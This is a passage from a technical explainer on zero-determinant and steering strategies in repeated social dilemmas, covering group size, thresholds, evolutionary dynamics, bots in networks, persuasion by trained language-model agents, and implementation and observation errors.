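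This also explains why steering works so well with two players. If one player is the enforcer, the other is the only outsider, so it in effect plays in a group of one and gets the full multiplied value of its own contribution.

A lone enforcer that can see who contributed could focus on one player. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, allow the enforcer to give the others unequal weights in the average. At the extreme, it could ignore all but one player and copy that player's last move, which would equalise their two payoffs. In the five-player example, each contribution by the chosen player would then bring it 0.6 directly and another 0.6 through the enforcer's reply, more than the 1 it costs. But the enforcer would not respond to the other three. If the group's members also deal with each other in pairs,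 an enforcer can respond to each of them separately.

The calculation assumes that the remaining outsiders don't react. *Evolutionary performance* simulated groups with r = 2 in which they could react. One player kept a fixed strategy while the others switched among five zero-determinant strategies, including never contributing, always contributing and proportional tit-for-tat. In small groups, the others tended to become cooperative if the fixed player was extortionate, fair or generous. In groups of eight, the fixed player's strategy made little difference, except that the others exploited a fixed player who always contributed. The fixed player's payoff fell as the group grew, whatever its strategy.

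### Punishing everyone for one defection

A single player can deter a lone defector in some larger groups if it gives up the linear relation. In *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, Li and Hao (2018) look for what they call *cooperation enforcing* strategies, under which every opponent gets less than the full-cooperation payoff unless everybody cooperates. One example is grim trigger, which starts when any one player fails to contribute.

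In the five-player example, the fifth player would then get only 1.8 by defecting, because the enforcer stops contributing altogether. More forgiving versions also work. Under Li and Hao's conditions, a player that always stops after a single defection can resume with any probability below ½ while three of the four others are contributing. Proportional tit-for-tat resumes with probability ¾, which is too forgiving.

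Li and Hao prove that such strategies exist only if r is greater than n/2. Their argument uses the same situation, one defector among players who always contribute. The enforcer's harshest response is to withhold its own contribution forever, which leaves the defector with rc(n − 2)/n. If r is at most n/2, this is at least as much as the defector would get from full cooperation. No strategy of any kind could do more, so the obstacle applies to all strategies, not only zero-determinant ones. Experimenters commonly choose r between 0.3n and 0.75n, so the condition would hold in some of their games and fail in others.

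In a group of five, a single grim-trigger player deters a lone defector if r is above 2.5, while a single proportional tit-for-tat player needs r to be at least 4. The difference grows with group size. If several players can coordinate in a group of 20 with r = 3, six grim-trigger players would be enough, compared with 17 proportional tit-for-tat players.

The harsher punishment also hurts bystanders. With a grim-trigger player in the five-player example, the three unconditional contributors get 0.8 each after the fifth player defects, compared with 1.25 under proportional tit-for-tat. The grim-trigger player gets 1.8, the same as the defector.

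These strategies are also better at protecting cooperation than at starting it. A player can reach the full payoff only if everybody else cooperates too. In a group where the others have stopped contributing, a player that resumes alone gets back 0.6 for every 1 it contributes, and a grim-trigger enforcer doesn't resume contributing in response. With at least three proportional tit-for-tat players in the group of five, each of the other two earns a higher payoff by contributing, even if the other one never does. However, Li and Hao report simulations in which their strategies promoted cooperation among opponents that learned and colluded with each other.

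### A critical mass of generous players

Hilbe and colleagues argue that a generous alliance can overcome the problem of individual incentives once it reaches a critical mass, because outsiders then do best by being generous too, and the alliance sustains itself. Their equilibrium theorem covers a single outsider in a group where everyone else is generous. For that player, cooperating is a best response only if the slope is at least (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 0.75 in a group of five and 0.947 in a group of 20. At exactly that slope, the player gets the same payoff whatever it does.

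In a large group, a generous strategy rewards cooperation only if it is almost fair, because the response is already small for each player and generosity shrinks it further. We can see this in the five-player example by comparing what a lone defector gets when the rest of the group always contributes.

| Number of enforcers | Defector's payoff if they are fair | Defector's payoff if they are generous (s = 0.8) |
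|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.81 |

Cooperating gives a payoff of 2, so two fair players are enough to remove the temptation to defect, but it takes four generous players to do the same. However, if all four other players use the fair strategy, proportional tit-for-tat, a single permanent defector eventually ends all contributions, and everyone gets 0. Four generous players would still get 1.06 each against the same defector.

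The reply therefore seems correct, but it loses the most attractive part of the steering claim, that one player can do it alone. In a group of 20 with r = 3, an alliance needs most of the group to enforce even a fair strategy, and somebody has to persuade or program those players to adopt it. Hilbe and colleagues leave how alliances form to later work. *Evolutionary performance* concludes that repetition isn't enough to sustain cooperation in large groups, and suggests alliances, extra dealings in pairs or central institutions, although steering was supposed to make central institutions unnecessary.

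### How long the game must last

Discounting, which makes later rounds count for less, limits the enforcer further. Govaert and Cao prove that exactly fair strategies never exist in these games under discounting. With proportional tit-for-tat, the error from the opening round makes the enforcer's payoff differ from the others' average by at most (1 − δ)c, which is 0.01 when δ = 0.99 and c = 1.

Generous and extortionate strategies can still be exact. In the public goods game, an allowed slope s requires a discount factor of at least

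(1 − (1 − s)(r − r/n)) / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − r/n))

This threshold rises towards 1 as the slope approaches 1. In a large group, a generous strategy has to be nearly fair to make cooperation a best response, but the closer it is to fair, the longer the game has to last. Govaert and Cao combine the two conditions into a minimum discount factor for a generous equilibrium. For r = 3, this minimum takes the following values.

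| Group size | Lowest slope for a generous equilibrium | Lowest discount factor | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.947 | 0.89 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.98 | 49 |

These games are fairly short even for a group of 100. Their length is a much smaller obstacle than getting every player to use the strategy, as the equilibrium requires.

Extortion has no such minimum. Govaert and Cao show that a group in which everyone uses a sufficiently extortionate strategy is in equilibrium for any positive discount factor. Every player then gets 0, and none can gain by cooperating alone.

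### When a minimum number must contribute

Many joint projects produce nothing unless enough people take part. *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (Frieswijk, Govaert and Cao, 2021) studies a public goods game in which the pool pays out only if at least m players contribute. If fewer do, the contributors lose their money.

No equalizers exist in this game, and a higher minimum number of contributors forces generous strategies closer to fair. In a group of five with r = 3, the lowest slope a generous player can enforce is 0.58 without a minimum, 0.75 if three must contribute and 0.83 if four must. Rounds that fall just short of the minimum cause this limit. Suppose four players must contribute, and only the enforcer and two others do. All three lose 1 and nobody gets anything, so the other four players average −0.5. A generous relation with slope s = 0.6 would require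 them to average +0.2. The enforcer can't enforce that relation because it has already contributed and can't do more to raise their payoffs. Extortionate strategies are less affected, and in this example a minimum of up to four doesn't restrict them at all.

A narrower choice of slopes doesn't necessarily make steering harder, however. In the earlier example, one proportional tit-for-tat player plays with three unconditional contributors and a fifth player who is tempted to defect. Suppose the project now needs at least four contributors. If the fifth player defects, the project succeeds only when the tit-for-tat player contributes, which happens in ¾ of rounds. The defector gets 2.4 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1.8, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Without the minimum, it would average 2.25 and gain by defecting.

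## Steering agents in populations and networks

An enforcer keeps its strategy regardless of its payoff, but in a population where players copy whoever is doing well, a strategy lasts only if others keep copying it.

Evolutionary game theorists usually model a population in which everyone plays a long repeated game with everyone else. Now and then, one member compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The switch is more likely when the other's payoff is higher. Occasionally a member, called a *mutant*, tries a new strategy instead.

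### Extortioners among themselves

As extortion spreads, extortioners meet each other more often, and they get only 1 each when they do. The next table gives a player's payoff in a population of win-stay, lose-shift players and extortioners with an extortion factor of 3, using the usual payoffs.

| Player's strategy | Meets an extortioner | Meets a win-stay, lose-shift player |
|---|---|---|
| Extort (factor 3) | 1.00 | 2.36 |
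| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 3.00 |

An extortioner outscores a win-stay, lose-shift player in every match between them. But whichever of these two strategies the opponent uses, a player earns more with win-stay, lose-shift than with extortion. In a large population, win-stay, lose-shift therefore replaces extortion, whatever share of the players starts with each strategy.

In a population of two, the extortioner is always ahead because each player's only opponent is the other. With these payoffs, the advantage disappears once there are more than four players. Hilbe and colleagues found the general condition for the donation game. Win-stay, lose-shift always earns more than the extortioner if the population is larger than 1 plus the extortion factor.

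Players who always cooperate are easier to exploit. An extortioner averages 3.73 against each of them, so extortion spreads in a large population of cooperators until four ninths of the players extort. The population average is then about 2.52, down from 3 when everyone cooperated. This mixture doesn't last either, because a permanent defector would average 3.22 in it.

Hilbe and colleagues also let mutants use any memory-one strategy and introduced ten million of them into simulated populations of different sizes, with b = 3 and c = 1. They counted a type of strategy as favoured if the population spent more time near it than chance would predict. Extortioners, equalizers and zero-determinant strategies as a whole were favoured only in populations of up to about ten. Larger populations mostly settled on strategies like win-stay, lose-shift and had higher average payoffs.

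### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Extortioners can still help a larger population escape mutual defection. A win-stay, lose-shift player can't do this alone. Against a permanent defector it averages 0.5 points per round while the defector averages 3, so it dies out in a population of defectors. An extortioner soon defects against a permanent defector too, and both then get 1 point per round. Extortioners therefore do no worse than the defectors around them and sometimes take over by chance.

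Once they have, cooperation becomes advantageous. A win-stay, lose-shift player gets 1.45 from each extortioner, more than extortioners get from each other, so the strategy can spread. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, populations with only permanent defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players mostly defected, whatever their size. When the researchers added extortioners, win-stay, lose-shift prevailed if the population was large enough. Adding tit-for-tat had the same effect.

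In a later paper, Hilbe and colleagues tested this by banning all strategies close to extortion from a simulated population of zero-determinant players. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and in large populations cooperation almost never started. Extortion is therefore most useful as a step toward cooperation in large populations, where it doesn't last, but it tends to persist in very small ones.

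### Why generous strategies spread

Suppose all N members of a population use the same zero-determinant strategy, with slope s and baseline l, except for one mutant with a slightly higher baseline. When the mutant plays another member, each point added to the mutant's baseline raises the mutant's payoff by s/(1 + s) and the other player's by 1/(1 + s). These values come from solving together the two payoff relations that the players enforce.

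The other player gains more, but it meets the mutant in only one of its N − 1 matches. The mutant gains in all of its own. Its average payoff therefore rises above everyone else's if

s > 1/(N − 1)

This agrees with Hilbe and colleagues' analysis. Above this threshold, small mutations gradually raise the baseline from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so extortionate populations become generous. Below it, the baseline falls. Extortion can therefore be stable in a population of size N only if the extortion factor exceeds N − 1. In a population of 100, an extortioner would have to demand more than 99 times its opponent's gain.

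Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked when a generous population can also resist mutants that are very different from it. A mutation that doesn't affect payoffs has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy *robust* if no mutant has a better chance than 1/N of taking over a population that uses it. They assume *weak selection*, meaning that payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom.

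If a generous player falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by d, the mutant falls short by only sd. However, the two losses don't count equally. A mutant that is spreading passes through every share of the population from one member to nearly all. Averaged over this process, the mutant's loss has a weight of 2N − 1 and the generous player's loss a weight of N + 1. The generous population is robust if s(2N − 1) is at least N + 1, so

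s ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

This covers mutants with longer memories and even the most dangerous mutants, which cooperate fully with each other but not with the generous players.

| Population size | Slope above which the baseline rises | Lowest slope for a robust generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The threshold for robustness approaches ½ but never reaches it, so in every finite population the generous strategy from earlier sections, with a slope of exactly ½, narrowly misses it. Stewart and Plotkin write that the most successful generous strategies are not too generous.

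They also proved that, in a population of more than two players, a robust generous strategy is more likely than a neutral mutant to replace any zero-determinant strategy with a lower baseline. In simulations of 100 players who could use only zero-determinant strategies, populations that started with extortion became generous.

When mutants could use any memory-one strategy, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near robust generous strategies as expected by chance. This is compatible with the finding that large populations don't favour zero-determinant strategies as a whole, because the robust generous ones are a small part of that family and most of the others do badly. Robust generous strategies are also a tiny part of all memory-one strategies, so a population could spend 100 times as long near them as expected by chance and still not be generous most of the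 time.

### How generosity can be lost

A population can lose a generous strategy even if the strategy is robust. When everyone is generous, everyone always cooperates, so a player that cooperates unconditionally earns exactly as much as the others. Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them, and the population may fall back into defection. Hilbe and colleagues describe a cycle in which larger populations spend more of their time cooperating. For steering, this means that a population can lose its enforcers because everyone is cooperating.

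Larger groups make generosity harder to sustain. *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2021) studies populations whose members play public goods games in groups of n. In the notation used here, a very large population of zero-determinant players moves towards generosity only if the slope exceeds (n − 2)/(n − 1). The same threshold applies to a generous equilibrium in the last section. It rises from 0 for groups of two to 0.89 for groups of ten.

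In their simulations, the multiplier was three quarters of the group size and the generous players had a slope of 0.91. In groups of two, three and five, the generous players prevailed over permanent defectors if the population was large enough. In groups of ten, they always lost, in populations of 10 to 1,000, even though their slope was slightly above the threshold.

Extortion can last in a large population if the extortioners and their victims evolve separately, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with its own population of 25 symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host). When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times as fast, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation.

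The side that evolved more slowly won because slow evolution works as a commitment. Hosts facing cooperative symbionts can do even better by always defecting, but if they adapt quickly to exploit this, the symbionts stop cooperating.

### A tournament of 204 strategies

Most of these results concern memory-one strategies. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for extortion in a much more varied collection of 204 strategies, many with longer memories. For each match, they recorded how often a player cooperated after each of the four outcomes and calculated how far these frequencies were from those of the nearest extortionate strategy. The method measures how a player behaves towards a particular opponent, whatever rule the player follows.

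| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy, a trained lookup table | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| Best generous zero-determinant strategy listed | 31 | 2.72 | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 88 | 2.62 | 10% |
| Extortionate, factor 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% |
| Always defects | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

The extortioner in the table spent 65% of its rounds in mutual defection. The best strategies cooperated with each other but behaved almost like extortioners towards some weaker opponents. When Knight and colleagues simulated a population that started with equal shares of the strategies, only high-scoring ones survived. Strategies whose behaviour varied more between opponents were more likely to survive.

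Knight and colleagues conclude that unconditional extortion is self-defeating and that adaptable strategies last. The ranking depends on which strategies are entered, and researchers had trained several of the leading ones to score highly in this kind of tournament. Still, the result is awkward for steering by example, because others would copy agents that adjust their terms to each opponent, whereas an enforcer has to offer everyone the same terms. The generous enforcer did stay in the top sixth without adapting.

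### Placing fixed agents in a network

A designer can avoid the problem of copying by adding agents that never change strategy. Whether they influence the others depends on who meets whom and on how the others learn. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) simulated players on a network who chose among five strategies. When players imitated their neighbours, extortion and unconditional cooperation always died out. When they instead switched to whichever strategy gave the highest payoff at that moment, all five could survive if the temptation to defect was large enough or some players had many more neighbours than others.

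*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) calculates how many fixed agents a designer would need. Its main example is a random network of 800 nodes, each with four neighbours. Some nodes are bots and the rest are simulated people, who either cooperate or defect with all their neighbours in a donation game. At each step, a randomly chosen person copies a neighbouring person, with a slight preference for those with higher payoffs. In the main version of the model, nobody copies the bots.

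The bots reward cooperation and punish defection. A person gets b − c from a bot by cooperating and 0 by defecting, which is what always cooperating and always defecting would earn in a long game against tit-for-tat. But the bots aren't zero-determinant players, because the model doesn't include their payoffs and so there is no relation between payoffs for them to enforce.

Without bots, cooperation has the advantage if b/c is greater than k, the number of neighbours. Otherwise, the share of bots in the network must exceed

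((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1)

If cooperating costs half of the benefit it creates and everyone has four neighbours, this is (0.5 × 4 − 1)/3, or one third. The next table gives other cases and includes *neutral* bots, which give everyone 0 whatever they do.

| Cost as a share of the benefit (c/b) | Rewarding bots, 4 neighbours | Neutral bots, 4 neighbours | Rewarding bots, 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
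| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.29 | 5% | 17% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 89% | 72% |

Neutral bots help because they take up places that other people would have filled. Cooperators then have fewer defectors next to them, so clusters of cooperators survive more easily. Part of the effect therefore does not come from incentives.

Adding bots raises cooperation only up to a point. In the example with 800 nodes, c/b is about 0.29, and cooperation peaks when 40 to 50% of the nodes are bots. Fu and colleagues' formula gives 42% cooperation without bots and a peak of 78% when rewarding bots make up about 42% of the network. With neutral bots, the peak is only 56%. If rewarding bots make up 70% of the network, the formula gives about 67% cooperation, although it is less accurate when bots outnumber people.

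New behaviour is rare in this model, so nearly everyone is usually doing the same thing. A figure of 78% therefore means that cooperation prevails about 78% of the time, not that 78% of people cooperate at any given moment.

The decline beyond the peak comes from the assumption that people learn only by copying other people. A defector with four bots for neighbours would earn more by cooperating, but has nobody to copy. Someone who experimented could notice the higher payoff and switch, so the best share for real people could be quite different. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not update their behaviour as the model assumes. They again found a minimum and an optimal share in simulations where language models controlled the bots, but the people were simulated there too. In Harrell and Traeger's experiments with real people, calling a partner a bot made participants much less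 cooperative.

Even if the model is right, a designer needs many bots when cooperating means giving up a lot. A share of one third means one bot for every two people. However, these bots deal with each neighbour separately, so they avoid the main weakness of an enforcer in a shared group.

### Alliances in engineered networks

In *Egoistic Incentives Based on Zero-Determinant Alliances for Large-Scale Systems*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2020) proposed placing zero-determinant players in networks such as file-sharing systems, where users are tempted to take without giving. Those of these players that share a neighbour form an alliance. They give that neighbour the highest payoff they can enforce if it cooperates and the lowest if it defects. An algorithm searches for the best places to put these players. The system doesn't need to keep a reputation score or a payment record for each user.

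The researchers tested this only in simulations, using a network of 54 devices based on recorded Bluetooth contacts and artificial networks of 80 nodes. Enforcers worked best where nodes had many connections. In a star-shaped network, where every node connects only to the centre, a single enforcer at the centre raised the average probability of cooperating to 73%, and adding more made no difference.

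The 73% follows directly from the formula Wang and colleagues assumed, which turns the difference between the payoffs for cooperating and defecting into a probability of cooperating. In the star network the enforcer makes this difference 1 point, for which the formula gives e/(1 + e), or 73%. They didn't simulate users who learn from repeated play. The simulation also grants the enforced payoff immediately, whereas an equalizer controls only the average over many rounds.

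A more basic problem is that the simulated game isn't a social dilemma. The researchers set the multiplier at 2n + 3 for a group of n players, so a player who contributes 1 gets back more than 2 and gains by contributing even without an enforcer. The simulated users still treat contributing as a loss of 1 point, because the researchers compare it with defecting when one more of the other players cooperates. The proposal may work in a real social dilemma, but these simulations don't test that.

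### Persuasion instead of incentives

A single agent may be able to influence a group with fewer resources by talking to it. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the language model Qwen3-14B to argue for cooperation and put it on a team with four untrained copies. The team played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against another team. In each round, its members gave their recommendations in turn and then chose the team's move by majority vote. With the trained agent, or *seed*, the team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%.

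Unlike an enforcer, which changes an opponent's incentives, the seed persuades agents on its own side, with whom it shares a payoff. To train it, Hsing and colleagues had a larger model play 10,000 games and kept examples of principled arguments for cooperating whatever the other team did. They removed examples that reasoned in terms of retaliation, which an enforcer relies on. A team that cooperates unconditionally gives a selfish opponent a strong reason to defect.

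When the seed could state its vote but not argue for it, cooperation was only 38%, which suggests that the arguments matter. But muting the seeds seems to have changed more than what their teammates heard, because cooperation was still only 50% when four of the five agents were muted seeds, enough to win any vote.

The effect also varied with the scenario used to present the game. In one set of runs, one seed in a team of five raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the teams were allocating computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% when they were in a trade war. In teams of ten, one seed raised cooperation to at least 98% in both scenarios. The larger group helped because every argument reached more listeners, whereas an enforcer's influence on each member shrinks as the group grows.

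Hsing and colleagues also simulated 100 agents that met in pairs to trade without an audience, and the seeds lost much of their advantage. Untrained agents completed 34.8% of their trades with each other when there were no seeds, 30.2% when seeds made up 40% of the population, and 38.2% when seeds made up half. The improvement with half seeds was clearer late in the simulation, when the rate was 55.3%, compared with 17.9% without seeds.

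Persuasion can also steer agents toward defection. When the researchers trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among untrained copies of another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

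## Errors in acting and observing

Most results so far assume that players always make the move they intend and correctly see what the others did. In practice, people press the wrong button and programs misread data. An *implementation error* is a move other than the one the player intended. An *observation error* is a wrong reading of another player's move.

Errors can undermine steering by pushing the payoffs off the line the enforcer is trying to impose, or by leaving them near that line but at a point where the players rarely cooperate. Occasional implementation errors barely move the payoffs off the line, but with some strategies they ruin cooperation.

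### The payoff relation when the enforcer slips

Suppose a tit-for-tat enforcer makes the wrong move with probability ε in each round. Its actual strategy is then (1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε), and the constraint on the long-run shares of the four outcomes becomes

(1 − ε)(v₃ − v₂) = ε(v₁ − v₄)

The enforcer gains 5 points on the opponent whenever it exploits it and loses 5 whenever the opponent exploits the enforcer, so

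enforcer's payoff − opponent's payoff = 5ε/(1 − ε) × (v₁ − v₄)

Here v₁ is the share of mutual cooperation and v₄ the share of mutual defection. If the enforcer slips once in a hundred rounds, the payoffs differ by at most about 0.05 points, whatever the opponent does. The opponent's slips don't change this limit, because they are part of its behaviour.

Every zero-determinant strategy built with the correction rule has a similar limit. One slip changes the enforcer's cooperation by one move, which is worth 1/φ points of imbalance, so the average imbalance can't exceed ε/φ in either direction. For the generous strategy worked out earlier, (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), the limit is also 0.05 points when ε is 0.01.

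An enforcer that knows its error rate can sometimes remove even this deviation by aiming for slightly different probabilities. To play the equalizer (0.75, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25) with a 1% error rate, it should aim for about (0.755, 0.245, 0.5, 0.245). But it can only approximate generous, extortionate and fair strategies, because errors prevent it from choosing any action with certainty. Generous strategies require cooperating with certainty after mutual cooperation, extortionate strategies require defecting with certainty after mutual defection, and fair strategies require both.

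### Chains of retaliation

Two tit-for-tat players have a much bigger problem, which doesn't show up in the payoff relation. Suppose the first player defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects |

They keep taking turns like this until one slips again. If the player who was about to defect slips, both return to cooperation. If the player who was about to cooperate slips, both defect until the next mistake. In the long run, each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of the rounds, so both players average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 instead of 3. As *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out, two players who choose at random would average the same.

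Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 in the long run however rare their errors are, but they take longer to reach that average when errors are rarer. *The Art of War* notes that tit-for-tat needs a relatively large number of rounds to settle into its long-run pattern. If each player errs 1% of the time, the two average 2.90 over 20 rounds, 2.62 over 100 and 2.29 over 1,000.

Both players' payoffs stay equal, so the relation holds even as cooperation collapses. The collapse happens only if both players retaliate. An opponent that always cooperates doesn't retaliate after the enforcer's errors, and gets 2.97 to the enforcer's 3.02. Always cooperating is still the opponent's best response, so errors don't remove the incentive to cooperate. But errors make tit-for-tat a poor choice for a designer who expects its enforcers to meet each other. They also make tit-for-tat easier to displace in a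 population, since a player that always tries to cooperate averages 2.96 against tit-for-tat players, who average only 2.25 among themselves.

Generous players break the chain sooner. Suppose both use (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) and one defects by mistake. In the next round, the player that slipped cooperates with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3, so there is already a 24% chance that both do. If they end up in mutual defection instead, each still cooperates with probability 0.2 in every round. Let u be the expected number of rounds before mutual cooperation returns, counting from a round in which only one player defected, and let d be the same number counting from mutual defection. If there are no further slips,

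u = 1 + 0.62u + 0.14d

d = 1 + 0.32u + 0.64d

This gives u = 5.4 and d = 7.6. A slip therefore disrupts cooperation for between five and six rounds on average, including the slip itself. The player that slipped loses about 3.3 points in total and the other about 6.7, an average of 5 each. In general, when slips are rare, two identical generous players lose an average of 1/(2φ(1 − s)) points each per slip. This loss grows without limit as the slope approaches 1.

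The next table shows what happens when φ = 1/5 and the baseline is 3.

| Slope | Average cost per player of a rare slip | Average payoff of two such players with 1% slips | What a permanent defector gets without slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | No limit | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 25 points | 2.70 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 2.91 | 1.89 |

The enforcer therefore faces a trade-off. The more readily it forgives accidents, the more it pays an opponent that defects on purpose.

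Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from mistakes even faster. After a slip, the player that slipped gets 5 points and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. After that round of mutual defection, both return to cooperation. The player that didn't slip loses 5 points and the other loses none, so the average loss is only 2.5 points per player. But with the usual payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift doesn't deter a permanent defector.

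### Two records of the same round

Players agree on what happened after an implementation error, but may disagree after an observation error. Suppose both cooperate but the enforcer mistakes the opponent's move for defection. The enforcer records CD and may retaliate, which the opponent, having recorded CC, would see as an unprovoked defection.

Errors in observing cause much the same chains of retaliation as errors in acting. Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes misread each other again average 2.25 in the long run, while two players using the generous strategy average 2.94 if each misreads 1% of moves. The effect of these errors on the payoff relation is more complicated.

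*Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2015) analyses zero-determinant strategies in games where players can misread each other's moves. In its model, each player receives a good or bad signal about the other's move. The player's payoff in that round depends on its own move and this signal, so the payoff can't reveal that the signal was wrong.

Let η be the probability that the enforcer misreads a move. After both players actually cooperate, the enforcer cooperates again with probability (1 − η)p₁ + ηp₂, because it sometimes reacts as if the opponent had defected. The opponent's strategy doesn't appear in this expression, so Press and Dyson's proof still works if these blended probabilities replace the original ones. The proof also holds however often the opponent misreads the enforcer.

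The blending limits which lines the enforcer can choose. A generous strategy must cooperate with certainty after real mutual cooperation. That requires both p₁ and p₂ to be 1, so an enforcer that had once cooperated could never retaliate. An extortionate strategy must never cooperate after real mutual defection, which requires both p₃ and p₄ to be 0, so once the enforcer had defected it could never return to cooperation.

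Hao and colleagues proved that "strong" extortion, in which the enforcer never gets less than the opponent, is impossible with any amount of noise. "Weak" extortion remains possible. The enforcer still gains more than the opponent from any improvement, but the baseline has to be higher than the mutual-defection payoff, so the enforcer gets less than the opponent if the opponent does badly enough. In one example with low noise, extortion factors below 1.78 were also impossible, which rules out slopes above 0.56. Equalizers remained possible, but noise narrowed the range of payoffs at which they could hold the opponent.

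No other kind of strategy can enforce the missing lines. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, proved that only zero-determinant strategies and *unconditional* ones, which cooperate with the same probability after every outcome, enforce a linear relation. Unconditional strategies produce downward-sloping lines, so they are no use for steering.

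Under observation errors, tit-for-tat enforces a line only if the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to the same total as the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. The usual payoffs don't meet this condition, since 3 + 1 = 4 and 5 + 0 = 5. Even when the condition holds, the line depends on the error rate. In an example from Mamiya and Ichinose with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, the slope of tit-for-tat's line falls from 1 without errors to 0.58 when a player using it misreads 10% of moves, 0.07 at 20% and −0.65 at 30%. At 30%, tit-for-tat punishes cooperation and rewards defection so often that the opponent does best by defecting.

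### How much error the strategies can tolerate

*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) shows exactly when equalizers and strategies with a positive slope exist. The analysis keeps the average payoffs, after allowing for errors, at 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, so the changes in the next table come from the enforcer's less reliable information, not from a change in the underlying dilemma.

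| Share of moves misread | Lowest discount factor for an equalizer | Payoffs at which an equalizer can hold the opponent | Steepest slope, no discounting | Steepest slope, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Strategies with a positive slope need a discount factor above the value in the second column. At an error rate of one third, the only remaining equalizer holds the opponent's payoff at 0.5 and works only without discounting. Above that rate, neither equalizers nor strategies with a positive slope exist. If the average payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit on the error rate would be two sevenths, or about 29%.

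Hao and colleagues left open whether generous strategies exist in noisy games. Mamiya and colleagues showed that they don't, because any observation error forces the baseline strictly between the mutual-defection and mutual-cooperation payoffs.

### Whether approximate control is enough

Mamiya and colleagues conclude that zero-determinant strategies would be difficult to achieve in the real world, where interactions are often noisy. They add that errors rule out the steeper slopes, which leaves the opponent with less reason to cooperate. Hao and colleagues, however, describe the strategies as highly robust to noise. The two groups' mathematics is compatible, and they disagree largely about how much control is enough.

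The exactly fair, generous and extortionate lines disappear if the enforcer misreads any moves, but lines very close to them remain if errors are rare. We can use the formulas from Mamiya and colleagues to calculate how close an enforcer with a slope of ½ can get to being generous when the average payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and there is no discounting.

| Share of moves misread | Highest possible baseline | Opponent's payoff if it always defects | Opponent's payoff if it always cooperates |
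|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 1.89 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 2.93 | 1.86 | 2.97 |
| 5% | 2.61 | 1.72 | 2.85 |
| 10% | 2.13 | 1.50 | 2.67 |

Errors hardly change the opponent's gain from switching to cooperation, which is slightly larger at a 10% error rate than without errors. At a 1% error rate, the enforcer can use approximately (1, 0.286, 0.799, 0.187), which is almost the same as the original strategy.

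The enforcer doesn't need to make this adjustment. If it keeps using (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), a misreading changes its next probability of cooperating by at most 0.7, which is equivalent to 3.5 points of imbalance. With a 1% error rate, the long-run payoffs therefore satisfy the original relation to within 0.035 points. McAvoy and colleagues' trained enforcer also missed its target line, but the opponent's best response was still efficient.

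So for error rates of a few percent, the reply that approximate control is enough seems right. At 20%, the pessimistic conclusion is more convincing, because the steepest available slope is only 0.23. With that slope, the opponent gains 0.62 points per round by switching from constant defection to constant cooperation, compared with 2 against tit-for-tat without errors.

These calculations assume that errors happen at random and at a constant rate. They don't cover an opponent that can disguise its defections, because such an opponent would choose when the enforcer misreads it. No one has proved that an opponent learning in small steps will always reach full cooperation when there are errors. Mamiya and colleagues list this as a problem for future work.

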